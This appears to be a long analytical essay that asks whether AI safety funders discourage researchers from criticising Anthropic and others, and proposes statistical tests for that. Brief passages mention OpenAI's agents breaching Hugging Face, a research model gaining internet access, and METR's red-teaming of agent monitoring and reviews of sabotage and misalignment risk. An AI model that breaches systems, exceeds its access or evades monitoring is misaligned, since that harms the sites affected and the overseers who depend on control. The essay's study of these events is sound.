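| Comparison group | Fall in June 2013 | Sensitivity factor |
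|---|---|---|
| 34 articles on infrastructure | 2% | 0.76 |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | 0.87 |
| 23 articles on domestic security | 19% | 0.91 |
| The other 17 articles from the terrorism list | about 22% | 0.95 |

Penney did not report the last row, which comes from subtracting his result for the 30 articles from his result for all 47. The other 17 articles are nearly all on less sensitive subjects, such as Nigeria, Pakistan and pirates. If fear drove readers away, they should have avoided "Car bomb" much more than "Nigeria", but views of the two groups fell by similar amounts. This is weak support for a chilling effect, though a frightened reader might have avoided anything that sounded like terrorism or the Middle East.

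The domestic security row is also uncertain. Penney describes that fall as statistically insignificant in his text, but his appendix gives it a p-value of 0.010. After he corrected for the similarity of neighbouring months, the fall shrank to 7%, which would put the factor at about 0.81. Whether the effect looks substantial or slight therefore depends on the choice of comparison group.

### A statistician's objections

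The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised the care Penney took but noted that the data covered only desktop computers while readers were moving to phones. That shift would more readily produce a gradual decline than a sudden drop, so it mainly weakens the evidence for a lasting effect.

A harsher review came from a lawsuit in which the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the surveillance. Penney (2018), in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, defended the study as evidence for Wikimedia. The Justice Department hired a statistician, at $560 an hour, to examine it. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, found that 35 of the 48 articles peaked in monthly views before May 2013, two in that month, and 11 later. He concluded that the revelations could not have caused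 declines that began before them.

The peaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because a single news story can determine an article's busiest month. If peaks fell at random over the 32 months, about 24 of the 48 would come before May 2013. In fact 35 did, which suggests that readership was lower later, as Salzberg accepts for many of the articles.

His better objection is that Penney's model assumes a single break in June 2013, so it can show one there even if the decline began months before. Combined views (without Hamas) were highest in April 2013, and they rose and fell several times on either side of June. Repeating the calculation with each of the other months as the supposed break would show whether June 2013 stands out.

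Salzberg also noticed that the articles "Recruitment" and "Fundamentalism" had identical counts in 30 of the 32 months, which he attributed to a copying error. The duplication made little difference to the results. In a further response, *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019), Salzberg reported that views in later years were at about their 2012–2014 levels, even after a correction for phones. If so, any chilling effect on Wikipedia readers was probably not permanent. Penney had left open whether it would last.

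### Google searches

Penney's design built on a study of Google searches about the same revelations. Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tracked 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Some terms came from the government list that Penney used. People at a start-up incubator supplied 101 embarrassing terms unrelated to national security, and Google's 50 most popular searches of the year served as a rough control.

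Nearly 6,000 online raters each judged one search term, estimating how likely a search for it was to get someone into trouble with the American government and, separately, with a friend. Searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%. Searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with a friend fell less, and mostly outside the United States.

People in America therefore seem to have become wary of the government in particular. To test whether AI safety researchers are wary of funders in the same way, an analyst could have raters score each topic for the risk of upsetting the funder and, separately, for the risk of upsetting colleagues. If silence followed only the risk of upsetting colleagues, money would be an unlikely cause.

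Google publishes search volumes as an index from 0 to 100, adjusted for total searches, so nobody outside the company can tell how many searches disappeared. A term's share can also fall because people search more for other things. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat responding to early coverage of the research, called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". It described the change as small but definite in the United States and absent elsewhere. The 2015 version of the research, however, reports a fall across countries.

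Some users may have switched search engines instead of giving up the searches. Marthews and Tucker note that DuckDuckGo, a private alternative, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic by the end of 2013. That is too little to explain a 10% fall in searches generally, but people with sensitive searches would have been the most likely to switch. Penney also cites work by Sören Preibusch on Microsoft's search engine and the anonymous browser Tor. It found that users changed their behaviour after the revelations, but that the changes "faded quickly".

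Both studies measured what people read in private. Researchers who criticise a funder do so under their own names, and the funder's staff may read the criticism, so the risk is much easier to see. But surveillance became front-page news on a known date, while grantees learn gradually what a funder dislikes, often through rumour.

### What two critics thought the funder disliked

To apply the test in AI safety, an analyst needs claims, made before anyone counted statements, about what the funder dislikes. Oliver Habryka made the most detailed ones in a 2024 LessWrong comment, which he labelled speculative, though he was confident of the broad trends. He believed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre, because Dustin Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and didn't want to be associated with the right. He thought grantees also had to show good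 judgement in public and avoid saying "weird or controversial stuff".

He took a milder view of how the funder treated criticism of AI companies. He thought that criticising OpenAI had become safe and that criticising Anthropic was "slightly risky", mainly for people who told the company that it was harmful or should stop. He thought people who mixed criticism with praise had little to worry about.

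Habryka expected that the funder would never state such rules and that people who missed the hints would just get less money. This may be true, but it is hard to disprove because the absence of written rules is consistent with it. An analyst should therefore turn each claim into a prediction about which grants the funder will make.

A second commenter, who was more relaxed than Habryka about playing politics, agreed with him about right-of-centre work and controversial speech. Their main complaint, though, was that people around the funder were under pressure to "stay in line" and to check with others before saying or doing anything. By their account, Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several efforts to explain the risks of AI bluntly to policymakers, although this had become less severe. They expected the funder to reply that the messengers were too inexperienced. Because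 the commenter had read Habryka's list and was answering him, their agreement with it is not independent confirmation, but their main complaint adds a topic he had not stressed.

### Luke Muehlhauser's account

Muehlhauser gave a different account shortly after the November 2024 election. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declines to fund most of what it sees, often because another donor would be a better fit, and that it considered disagreement from grantees "fine and normal". He said it had funded hundreds of people who had major disagreements with it, including some who doubted that AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. He also thought grantees criticised AI companies too rarely.

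Muehlhauser said his team regularly recommended proposals for conservative policy work to several funders. A reader noticed that he had not named Good Ventures among them and asked whether this meant anything. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He added that the limits were fuzzy, might change, and were far from a ban on anything "even slightly" right of centre. He also said the shortage was of promising proposals, not money.

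Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy worked with its critics. But his best guess was that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could affect whether Good Ventures approved a grant. Muehlhauser answered several of Habryka's points but not that one.

| Possible sensitive topic | Critics' claim in 2024 | Muehlhauser's account |
|---|---|---|
| Right-of-centre AI policy | The funder avoids all of it | Good Ventures declines some kinds, and other donors may pay |
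| Odd or controversial statements | They can cost a grantee support | Major disagreement is acceptable |
| Telling Anthropic to stop | Slightly risky | Criticism of AI companies is too rare |
| Blunt warnings to policymakers | The funder has discouraged them | People who expect catastrophe should say so loudly |
| Criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz | It could cost a grant | No direct answer |

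The first row has the best support, because the funder's representative confirmed part of the claim. Muehlhauser also wrote that most people in AI governance were personally left of centre, so this is the topic where agreement and general political caution are most likely to keep people quiet. The last row tests chilling more directly, but the evidence for it is one informed person's guess. Raters should see both sides' statements, and the analyst should report the result for each topic before averaging the results.

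### Checking the claims against later events

In his comment, Habryka named organisations that he thought could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, including Redwood Research, though he was "quite uncertain" about it. But by September 2026 Redwood was running on the $36 million Coefficient grant that Stan reported, and OpenAI had brought it in to help investigate how OpenAI's own agents had breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

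Habryka's guess may have been wrong when he made it, or the funder may have changed its mind over the next two years. The source of the money also matters, because Habryka was describing a funder that relied almost entirely on Good Ventures, and Coefficient has since raised more from other donors. An analyst should find out when Redwood applied and which donor paid.

Habryka also doubted that FAR.AI could get more money for some of its work, and by 2026 FAR.AI listed Coefficient among its principal supporters. This support is a weaker check on his doubt, because a grant for one project doesn't show that the funder would have paid for another.

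Coefficient said in October 2025 that some conservative groups might not suit Good Ventures. This supports Muehlhauser's milder claim that the donor declines some conservative work. It gives less support to Habryka's claim that the donor declines all of it.

These outcomes should lower an analyst's confidence in Habryka's guesses about particular organisations, but they are little evidence of whether grantees were afraid in 2024. If researchers believed his list, they might have kept quiet even where it was wrong. For each topic, the analyst should therefore rate how the funder would probably have reacted separately from how grantees at the time expected it to react, because chilling depends on what grantees expected.

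### A topic the funder won't pay for

A funder can decline to pay for work on a topic without silencing anyone. Of the foundation's 200 researchers, suppose that 100 work on topic A, for which it pays, and 40 on topic B, for which it doesn't. The topics are equally hard, and 30% of the people who work on each take a public position. Nobody else does. The rates for the whole group are then

A: 100 × 0.30 / 200 = 15%

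B: 40 × 0.30 / 200 = 6%

The ratio is 0.4, the same as the sensitivity factor in the opening example, but here nobody has withheld an opinion. Fewer people study topic B, so fewer have something to say about it. The public still hears less about B because of the foundation's choices, but letting people speak anonymously would not reveal any hidden opinions.

The analyst can correct for this by dividing by the number of people who know each topic well, as identified from publications, job descriptions and earlier posts. In the example, both rates become 30% and the sensitivity factor becomes 1. The correction works less well if people left topic B because they feared for their grants. Habryka reported that several organisations had received hints that they might lose all their funding if they worked in certain areas at all, including areas that Good Ventures had left in 2024. An organisation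 that stays out of such an area to protect its other grants is censoring its work as well as its speech, and dividing by the number of people still in the area would hide that.

Looking at unpaid opinions avoids much of this problem. Ana could write and post half a page on whether the foundation should support conservative groups in an evening, without a grant. An analyst could leave out research papers and official reports, and compare the number of personal posts on questions like this one with the number on equally hard political questions in which the foundation has no interest.

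## Criticism of Anthropic compared with criticism of OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI are unusually well-matched topics. Both companies sell some of the world's most capable AI models, and both say they want advanced AI to be safe. Former employees interviewed by Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* said that seven people who had worked at OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. A researcher who knows enough to judge one company usually knows enough to judge the other, so difficulty is unlikely to explain why someone criticises only one.

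Anthropic and OpenAI have different ties to the people who fund safety research. Two of the field's biggest donors invested early in Anthropic, and a co-founder of the field's largest funder now works there. If researchers are afraid of upsetting these people, they will probably criticise Anthropic more gently than OpenAI for similar behaviour, and the gap is likely to be widest among those who depend most on the funding. If researchers mostly agree with their funders and feel free to speak, their criticism will probably depend on what each company does. Oliver Habryka made a version of the first prediction in 2024, when he guessed that grantees took a slight risk by criticising Anthropic but not by criticising OpenAI.

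### Allowing for differences in conduct

Counting complaints about each company can't show whether funders silence researchers, because one company may have behaved better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims that Anthropic has. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, quotes him comparing AI development to a car that could go 200 miles an hour and saying that Anthropic has in effect chosen to drive at 90. If he is right, Anthropic deserves milder criticism than a rival that develops AI as fast as it can.

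But funded and unfunded researchers see the same conduct, so an analyst can use the unfunded group to estimate how much milder the criticism should be. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Sharply criticised OpenAI | Sharply criticised Anthropic | Anthropic rate divided by OpenAI rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unfunded researchers | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 100 funded researchers | 40 | 12 | 0.30 |

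The unfunded researchers criticise Anthropic three quarters as often as OpenAI. If the funded researchers applied the same standards, 30 of them would have criticised Anthropic, but only 12 did:

0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4

With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Fear or self-selection could account for the 18 missing critics.

The analyst can also go through pairs of similar events and ask each time which company a group treated more gently. Suppose that a group with no bias is gentler on Anthropic in half of the pairs, and a frightened group in 80% of them. If a dependent group was gentler on Anthropic in eight pairs out of ten, the likelihood ratio is

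(0.8 / 0.5)⁸ × (0.2 / 0.5)² ≈ 7

That favours chilling by 7 to 1, while five out of ten would favour agreement by about 9 to 1.

Closely matched events at the two companies are hard to find. For example, both had former staff under secret promises not to criticise them. But OpenAI threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they didn't sign, whereas Anthropic's promises were in severance agreements. Someone who was angrier with OpenAI might simply have thought the threat made its conduct worse. Raters who don't know which company did what should therefore score the seriousness of each event first.

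### The funders' ties to Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, the long-standing donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first big investment round, of $124 million, in May 2021 and is an observer on its board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money supplies most of Coefficient Giving's grants, invested in the same round. He was also once a board observer, according to a *New York Times* report of 19 November 2026 that Matrice Jacobine (2026) quotes in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. A grantee who leaves Coefficient Giving for the Survival and Flourishing Fund therefore moves from one early Anthropic investor's money to another's.

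Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from selling the shares. Their spokesman declined to tell the *Times* which nonprofit. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put the stake at $500 million and described the nonprofit as a vehicle for reinvesting the returns. By the time Anthropic listed its shares, the *Times* considered the stake worth billions. Any exact figure would soon be out of date, since Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

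The public evidence doesn't establish that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, holds these shares, though this is often assumed. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax filings, runs to June 2024, before the transfer. It gives total assets of $7.94 billion, of which a $500 million stake would have been about 6%, but doesn't list individual investments. The return for the year to June 2025 should show whether Good Ventures received the shares, since a gift of this size should appear among the contributions. If it doesn't appear, some other nonprofit has the shares.

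Even a donor who can't personally keep the gains may have more to give when Anthropic does well. Tallinn has written that the size of his giving rises and falls with his net worth. Critics often ask him why someone worried about AI invests in it, and part of his answer is that leading AI founders could easily raise the money elsewhere. Stan makes the broader point that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. A grantee may realize this too, although few people would be calculating enough to soften a blog post to protect a company's share price.

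Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy co-founder who now works at Anthropic, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had directly influenced Coefficient's grants, but objected that nothing guarantees it couldn't.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic within a few months of the couple giving up their stake, so one tie to the company grew closer as the other loosened. If grantees' tone towards Anthropic changed in 2025, the date alone wouldn't show which tie had affected it.

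The funder's earlier ties to OpenAI may offer a cleaner test. The couple gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit arm in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on its board from 2017 to 2021, as Mathews and Goldman report. Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business. If grantees hold back for fear of the funder, they should have criticised OpenAI more gently in those years and more harshly afterwards, with no similar change among unfunded critics. Nobody appears to have checked this. The sample may be too small, because the field was much smaller then and OpenAI had done less to criticise.

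### What the donor wants now

The test assumes that criticism of Anthropic displeases the people who fund safety research, which is less obvious than it was. On the day of the listing, Moskovitz told the *Times* that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". He had already posted similar worries on social media. A grantee of his who now urges the company to slow down is expressing a view that he shares.

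If fear of Moskovitz had been keeping grantees quiet about Anthropic, they should have criticized the company more freely once they knew this. But 19 November is a poor date for a before-and-after comparison, because on the same day Anthropic became a public company and, as Nolan reports, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. Any later rise in criticism therefore has at least three possible causes. The earlier social media posts might work better, provided the analyst can date them and show that grantees had read them.

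There is also a little testimony on the other side. A newcomer to the field wrote online that a few people had complained to them that Open Philanthropy had made it harder to argue publicly for AI safety policies, for fear of the effect on Anthropic. This is a secondhand account of unnamed people's impressions, so it shouldn't count for much, but it does give a reason to check whether grantees softened their support for laws that Anthropic opposed.

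### METR's two reports of October 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published assessments of both companies two days apart. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (22 October) reported gaps in OpenAI's oversight of the AI agents it uses internally.

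Both documents score 2 for severity and 3 for venue on the scale used for individual researchers. They are also specific, since each concerns a named document or system at a stated date. But some of the evidence about Anthropic consists of examples that the company kept out of the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers can't check all of the reasons for that conclusion.

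METR's wording was, if anything, harsher about Anthropic. With the rates assumed earlier, one pair of reports in which a dependent group was harsher on Anthropic would favour agreement over silencing by 2.5 to 1 (0.5 / 0.2). But METR was judging Anthropic's case that a risk was low, whereas it was looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system. The two teams also didn't have quite the same funding, because the work on OpenAI included a researcher from Redwood, which relies on a large Coefficient grant.

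METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* may allow a closer comparison. It covers the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. METR stated that, apart from any removals noted in the report, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. An analyst could take every passage about a named company, hide the name, and have two coders score it. This would hold the author, the period and the general question constant.

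Earlier reviews of Anthropic show another problem with judging tone from a finished document. METR (2026) reviewed a February version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a revised version that Anthropic sent in March. In May, METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, this time on the risk that Anthropic's models might automate AI research. Both times it included an appendix on how the two reviews differed. If a company fixes a fault between drafts, the evaluator can properly drop that criticism from its later review, and someone who read only the later review might mistake the evaluator's success for timidity. An analyst can avoid this mistake by scoring the first review and then checking whether each point that METR dropped corresponds to something Anthropic changed.

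The first review in this series covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Karnofsky wrote with three others. An evaluator dependent on Coefficient's grants would have been in the awkward position of reviewing work by its funder's co-founder. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions.

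### Who pays METR

METR seems not to depend on Coefficient. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that its predecessor got about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but that METR then sought other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the usual network. If so, we can learn little from METR's reviews about how people act when they depend on Coefficient. The reviews are more useful as a baseline for comparison with groups that do.

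This account of METR's funding needs to be confirmed against METR's own disclosures. The article's figures are too unreliable to calculate a share of income, because it gives $336 million first as the amount directed to AI safety since 2017 and then as Coefficient's giving to all causes since 2011. The second description must be wrong, since Coefficient gave more than $1 billion in 2025 alone.

METR also has ties that don't involve grants. Ajeya Cotra, for example, joined after nine years at Open Philanthropy. A former colleague of Karnofsky's might be reluctant to embarrass him, or might know him well enough to disagree with him comfortably.

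Testing whether financial dependence affects criticism requires groups with less varied income. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a widely signed statement on the risk of extinction from AI, got nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. An analyst could score how critical its staff were in everything they wrote about Anthropic and OpenAI in those years, then compare the ratio between the two companies with the ratio for METR's staff. Nobody appears to have done this for any dependent group.

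### Other critics of both companies

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, has closer ties to an Anthropic investor than METR does, because Tallinn is its main funder. An Anthropic researcher also serves on its advisory board and comments on how it calculates the ratings. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI scores twelve companies on 65 criteria and that Anthropic consistently comes first. SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to 1.9 and eventually to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5.

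The downgrades make it unlikely that SaferAI is too frightened to criticise its funder's investment. Anthropic may rank first because its practices are better or because SaferAI rates it more generously. SaferAI publishes its method, so outsiders could settle much of this by removing the companies' names from their safety policies and scoring the policies on the same 65 criteria. If these blind raters gave Anthropic 1.4 instead of 1.7 but agreed with SaferAI's scores for every other company, that would suggest a bias of 0.3 points in Anthropic's favour, though the bias could come from the adviser, from Tallinn, or from an honest liking for the company. The test would need raters who couldn't recognise Anthropic's prose, which may exclude most people in the field.

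Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, co-founded Guidelight, which sets safety standards for AI companies. He told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows think it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This criticism is very severe, and he made it under his own name. But it scores only 1 for specificity because he names no decision, so it doesn't count as sharp public criticism under the earlier definition. In the second quote, he was also reporting the views of unnamed researchers.

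The table puts these cases side by side.

| Critic | Tie to the funders | On Anthropic | On OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Apparently little money from Coefficient | Its argument that risk is low is far from adequate | Its oversight of internal agents has gaps |
| SaferAI | Tallinn is the main funder | Ranked first, but marked down three times | Ranked below Anthropic |
| Steven Adler | Co-founder previously worked for a funder | Many researchers think it the most dangerous company | No comparable remark in the same interview |
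| Jacob Coxon | Possible scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022 | Gambling with people's lives | The same, in the same sentence |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Is the donor | Should slow down and stop racing | Should do the same, as should everyone at the frontier |

None of them is clearly gentler with Anthropic, which is mild evidence against the strongest version of the chilling explanation, that nobody near the funders dares to attack the company. The evidence is only mild because journalists and newsletters found these people by looking for critics. The test depends most on researchers who condemned OpenAI for something and said nothing when Anthropic did it too, and reporters would have had no reason to write about them.

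### Bak-Coleman's objection to the evaluators

In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Guidelight, published an open letter about "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside an AI company much as resident inspectors work inside nuclear plants. The forum wrote that companies should rely on evaluators who are meaningfully independent. Bak-Coleman replied that many of the forum's members hardly meet that description.

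He argues from the structure of the field, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies in place of AI companies, a foundation named after carbon, and evaluators with a name like "Cleaner Futures". Few people would trust those evaluators to be independent merely because the oil money reached them through a charity.

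Bak-Coleman expected people to answer that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and that former company employees have sold their shares or changed their minds. He argues that the overall structure matters, and whether the public can reasonably trust it, rather than individual actions and intentions. He may well be right about public trust, since an evaluator that nobody trusts can't reassure anyone, even if it is honest.

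To show that the ties also change what people say, an analyst would have to compare his map of the ties with a record of statements. The analyst could score each of the twelve organisations on how much it depends on Anthropic's investors and on how much milder it is about Anthropic than about OpenAI. With only twelve organisations, the correlation between the scores would need to reach about 0.58 to be unlikely to have arisen by chance. The published record so far gives his critics some support, because METR and SaferAI are both close to the network he describes and have both criticised Anthropic in detail.

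### Reactions to changed safety rules

In 2026 Anthropic issued the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it promises to take as its models become more capable. Some critics had already accused it of quietly dropping promises in earlier revisions. In one online discussion, an Anthropic employee had said they would resign over a severe or wilful violation of the policy. A critic asked why the third version didn't count as one, and saw little value in following the official procedure for changing the rules if the company was always going to change them once they became too burdensome.

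OpenAI also changed its rules that year. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite them, and in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described new requirements, including a review before a model moves from research to wider use. The changes tightened OpenAI's rules after one of its research models gained limited internet access, whereas critics thought Anthropic had loosened its own. People who judged both companies by the same standard would therefore have criticized Anthropic more, and a funded researcher who treated the two revisions alike might have been holding back criticism of Anthropic.

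Nobody appears to have sorted the reactions to either revision by author and funding, though the job would be manageable. An analyst would collect what researchers published in the 60 days after each announcement, identify the people behind the usernames, and add their grant records only after scoring the texts. Including people who had commented on a company's previous rules but said nothing this time would also help, since they evidently follow the subject.

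### Access, expectations and friendship

Evaluators need access to unreleased models, which AI companies can give them and donors can't. METR tests these models only because companies let it, and no law requires them to. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that this puts pressure on evaluators, because they might lose access over a harsh finding. The pressure would come from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it would remain even if every early investor in Anthropic stopped funding safety research.

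The terms of access also affect how much an evaluator can publish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI described its terms for METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. So an evaluator could be equally frank about both companies and still publish more detail about one of them. These terms are too recent to explain differences in older reports.

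More access can also make criticism harsher, because people who see more find more faults. OpenAI at first planned to give METR two days on its premises for a separate investigation of its agents, then invited METR back twice to examine more data. A report based on only the first two days would probably have contained fewer specific complaints, whatever METR thought of the company. Alongside each score, the analyst should record the number of days, the systems an evaluator could examine, and any limits on publication.

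People also expect more of Anthropic because it has promised more. Moskovitz is said to have believed that Anthropic had a policy of not pushing AI capabilities beyond what rivals had already released. Some employees have replied that this was never an explicit commitment. Someone who gave Anthropic money, or recommended it to friends, because of such a promise may be angrier about a small lapse there than about a large one at OpenAI. That anger would push the scores in the opposite direction from chilling, and so hide it.

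Friendship probably has the opposite effect, making researchers gentler on Anthropic. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so many researchers at grant-funded nonprofits have former colleagues there. Ana, for example, might criticise OpenAI by name but call the same fault at Anthropic an "industry problem" because her old flatmate works on the team responsible. She would do this with or without a grant. Her flatmate may also have explained the team's decision to her, in which case she is better informed and may be right to be gentler.

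Funded researchers in this field often have friends at Anthropic, so the analyst needs to compare grantees who have never worked or lived with anyone there to unfunded researchers who have. If only the grantees are gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI, the funder is the more likely cause. If only the researchers with friends at Anthropic are gentler, the grants probably have little to do with it. The hardest part would be finding out who is friends with whom, because friendships, unlike grants, aren't publicly listed.

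## What is said privately or anonymously but not under a name

Ana publicly calls a fault at Anthropic an "industry problem", but she names the company and the team over dinner with a friend who works in another field. She knows and believes the same things in both places, so the difference is most likely due to her audience.

The same comparison works for funders. Suppose an anonymous survey of 100 researchers finds that 50 have a sharp criticism of the foundation that pays them, and 30 have one of a large university that pays none of them. Ten have published their criticism of the foundation under their own names, and 18 have published their criticism of the university. The voicing rates are

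foundation: 10 / 50 = 20%

university: 18 / 30 = 60%

If the researchers were as open about the foundation as they are about the university, 30 of the 50 critics would have spoken publicly, 20 more than did. Those 20 kept quiet for some reason that applies to the foundation and not to the university. If only 20% of critics had spoken publicly about each institution, the survey would still have found 40 silent critics of the foundation, but it would have given no reason to blame the foundation's money.

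Researchers may be guarded even in an anonymous survey, because the field is so small that a job title and a city can identify someone, and because they may not trust a promise of anonymity. A list experiment avoids this problem. The analyst shows half of the respondents four harmless statements and asks only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four statements plus a fifth, such as "My main funder has made a decision that did serious harm". If the first half agree with 2.0 statements on average and the second half with 2.3, about 30% of respondents agree with the fifth statement, but nobody can tell which ones.

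But the estimate is very imprecise. With 100 people in each half, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 58%. Surveying a thousand people, which is about the whole field, would still leave a margin of 12 points either way.

People can also misstate their views in private. A researcher may exaggerate to amuse a friend or, to be kind, agree with a colleague who has just lost a grant.

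### Stock analysts with two audiences

Economists have tried to tell deliberate distortion from honest optimism by comparing what the same people tell different audiences. Stock analysts often recommend shares more warmly than the companies deserve. They may sincerely believe in the companies, or want to please the companies' managers and persuade small investors to buy. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, separated these motives by comparing an analyst's recommendation on a company, which small investors tend to follow, with the same analyst's forecast of its earnings, which professional investors pay more attention to.

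An analyst who is honestly optimistic about a company should be optimistic in both the stock rating and the earnings forecast. Suppose most analysts rate a company "hold" and expect it to earn $2.00 a share. An analyst who rates it "buy" and forecasts $2.20 probably believes in it. One who rates it "buy" but forecasts $1.90 is optimistic in the rating and pessimistic in the forecast. *The cost of speaking in two tongues* (Li and Xing, 2019) reports that some analysts issue such a conflicting pair on the same day, which leaves little time for them to have changed their minds.

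Malmendier and Shanthikumar concluded that deliberate distortion by securities analysts was common, and more so where there were signs that an analyst's incentives conflicted with investors' interests. Without that link to incentives, their evidence would show only that analysts tailor what they publish. A study of AI safety researchers would similarly need to show that the gap between their private and public criticism widens as they become more dependent on the funder.

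But the pessimistic forecast may not be the analyst's true opinion either. Managers like to announce earnings that beat forecasts, so a low forecast may please them as much as a warm recommendation does. Similarly, a researcher who praises a foundation in public and criticizes it to a disappointed applicant may be telling both audiences what they want to hear.

AI safety researchers don't routinely publish their public and confidential views side by side, but someone could collect them. Researchers who publicly endorse a foundation's favourite research area could confidentially estimate the chance that it will produce a usable safety technique by 2030. They would do the same for an area that they endorse but the foundation doesn't fund. If they were pessimistic only about the foundation's favourite, their endorsement of it would look strategic.

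### The reviewers of *Democratising Risk*

The best-known account of a gap between private and public opinion in this field comes from existential risk studies, the academic study of human extinction and global catastrophe. It overlaps with AI safety because it covers risks from AI. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that one school of thought, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", dominated the subject. They described it as a combination of transhumanism, which sees value in moving beyond present human biology; total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total well-being; and strong longtermism, which gives the far future overwhelming moral weight. They thought that few people in the world shared this combination, and that relying on it might lead to dangerous policies.

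Both authors worked at institutes with ties to the field's donors. Carla Zoe Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which by their count had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Luke Kemp was at a Cambridge centre that Jaan Tallinn had co-founded. They also named Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, as someone whose writing strongly echoed the approach. The coding sheet lists the paper's target as a position the funder holds, rather than the funder itself.

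In a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described what happened before publication. The published text was version 28. More than twenty people had reviewed it, and Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they expected scepticism. Many of these reviewers argued with the paper on its merits and improved it. Others accused Cremer and Kemp of lacking rigour or having bad intentions. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the scholars they criticised would be upset.

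Some reviewers, often senior scholars, told the authors in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said that people who insisted the community welcomed criticism also tried to stop the paper from being published, largely because they feared offending funders. She said of the scholars' concerns, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

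Many readers of the paper privately thanked its authors for "standing in the firing line" and said they would not have dared to write such a paper. Some said they had reached the same conclusions independently but asked not to be named.

The people who sent thanks held a critical view but wouldn't voice it, so they lower v, the voicing rate. The senior scholars mostly rejected the criticism, so they weren't silent critics. They were passing on a fear of funders to younger researchers, and they could influence some of those researchers' jobs and grants.

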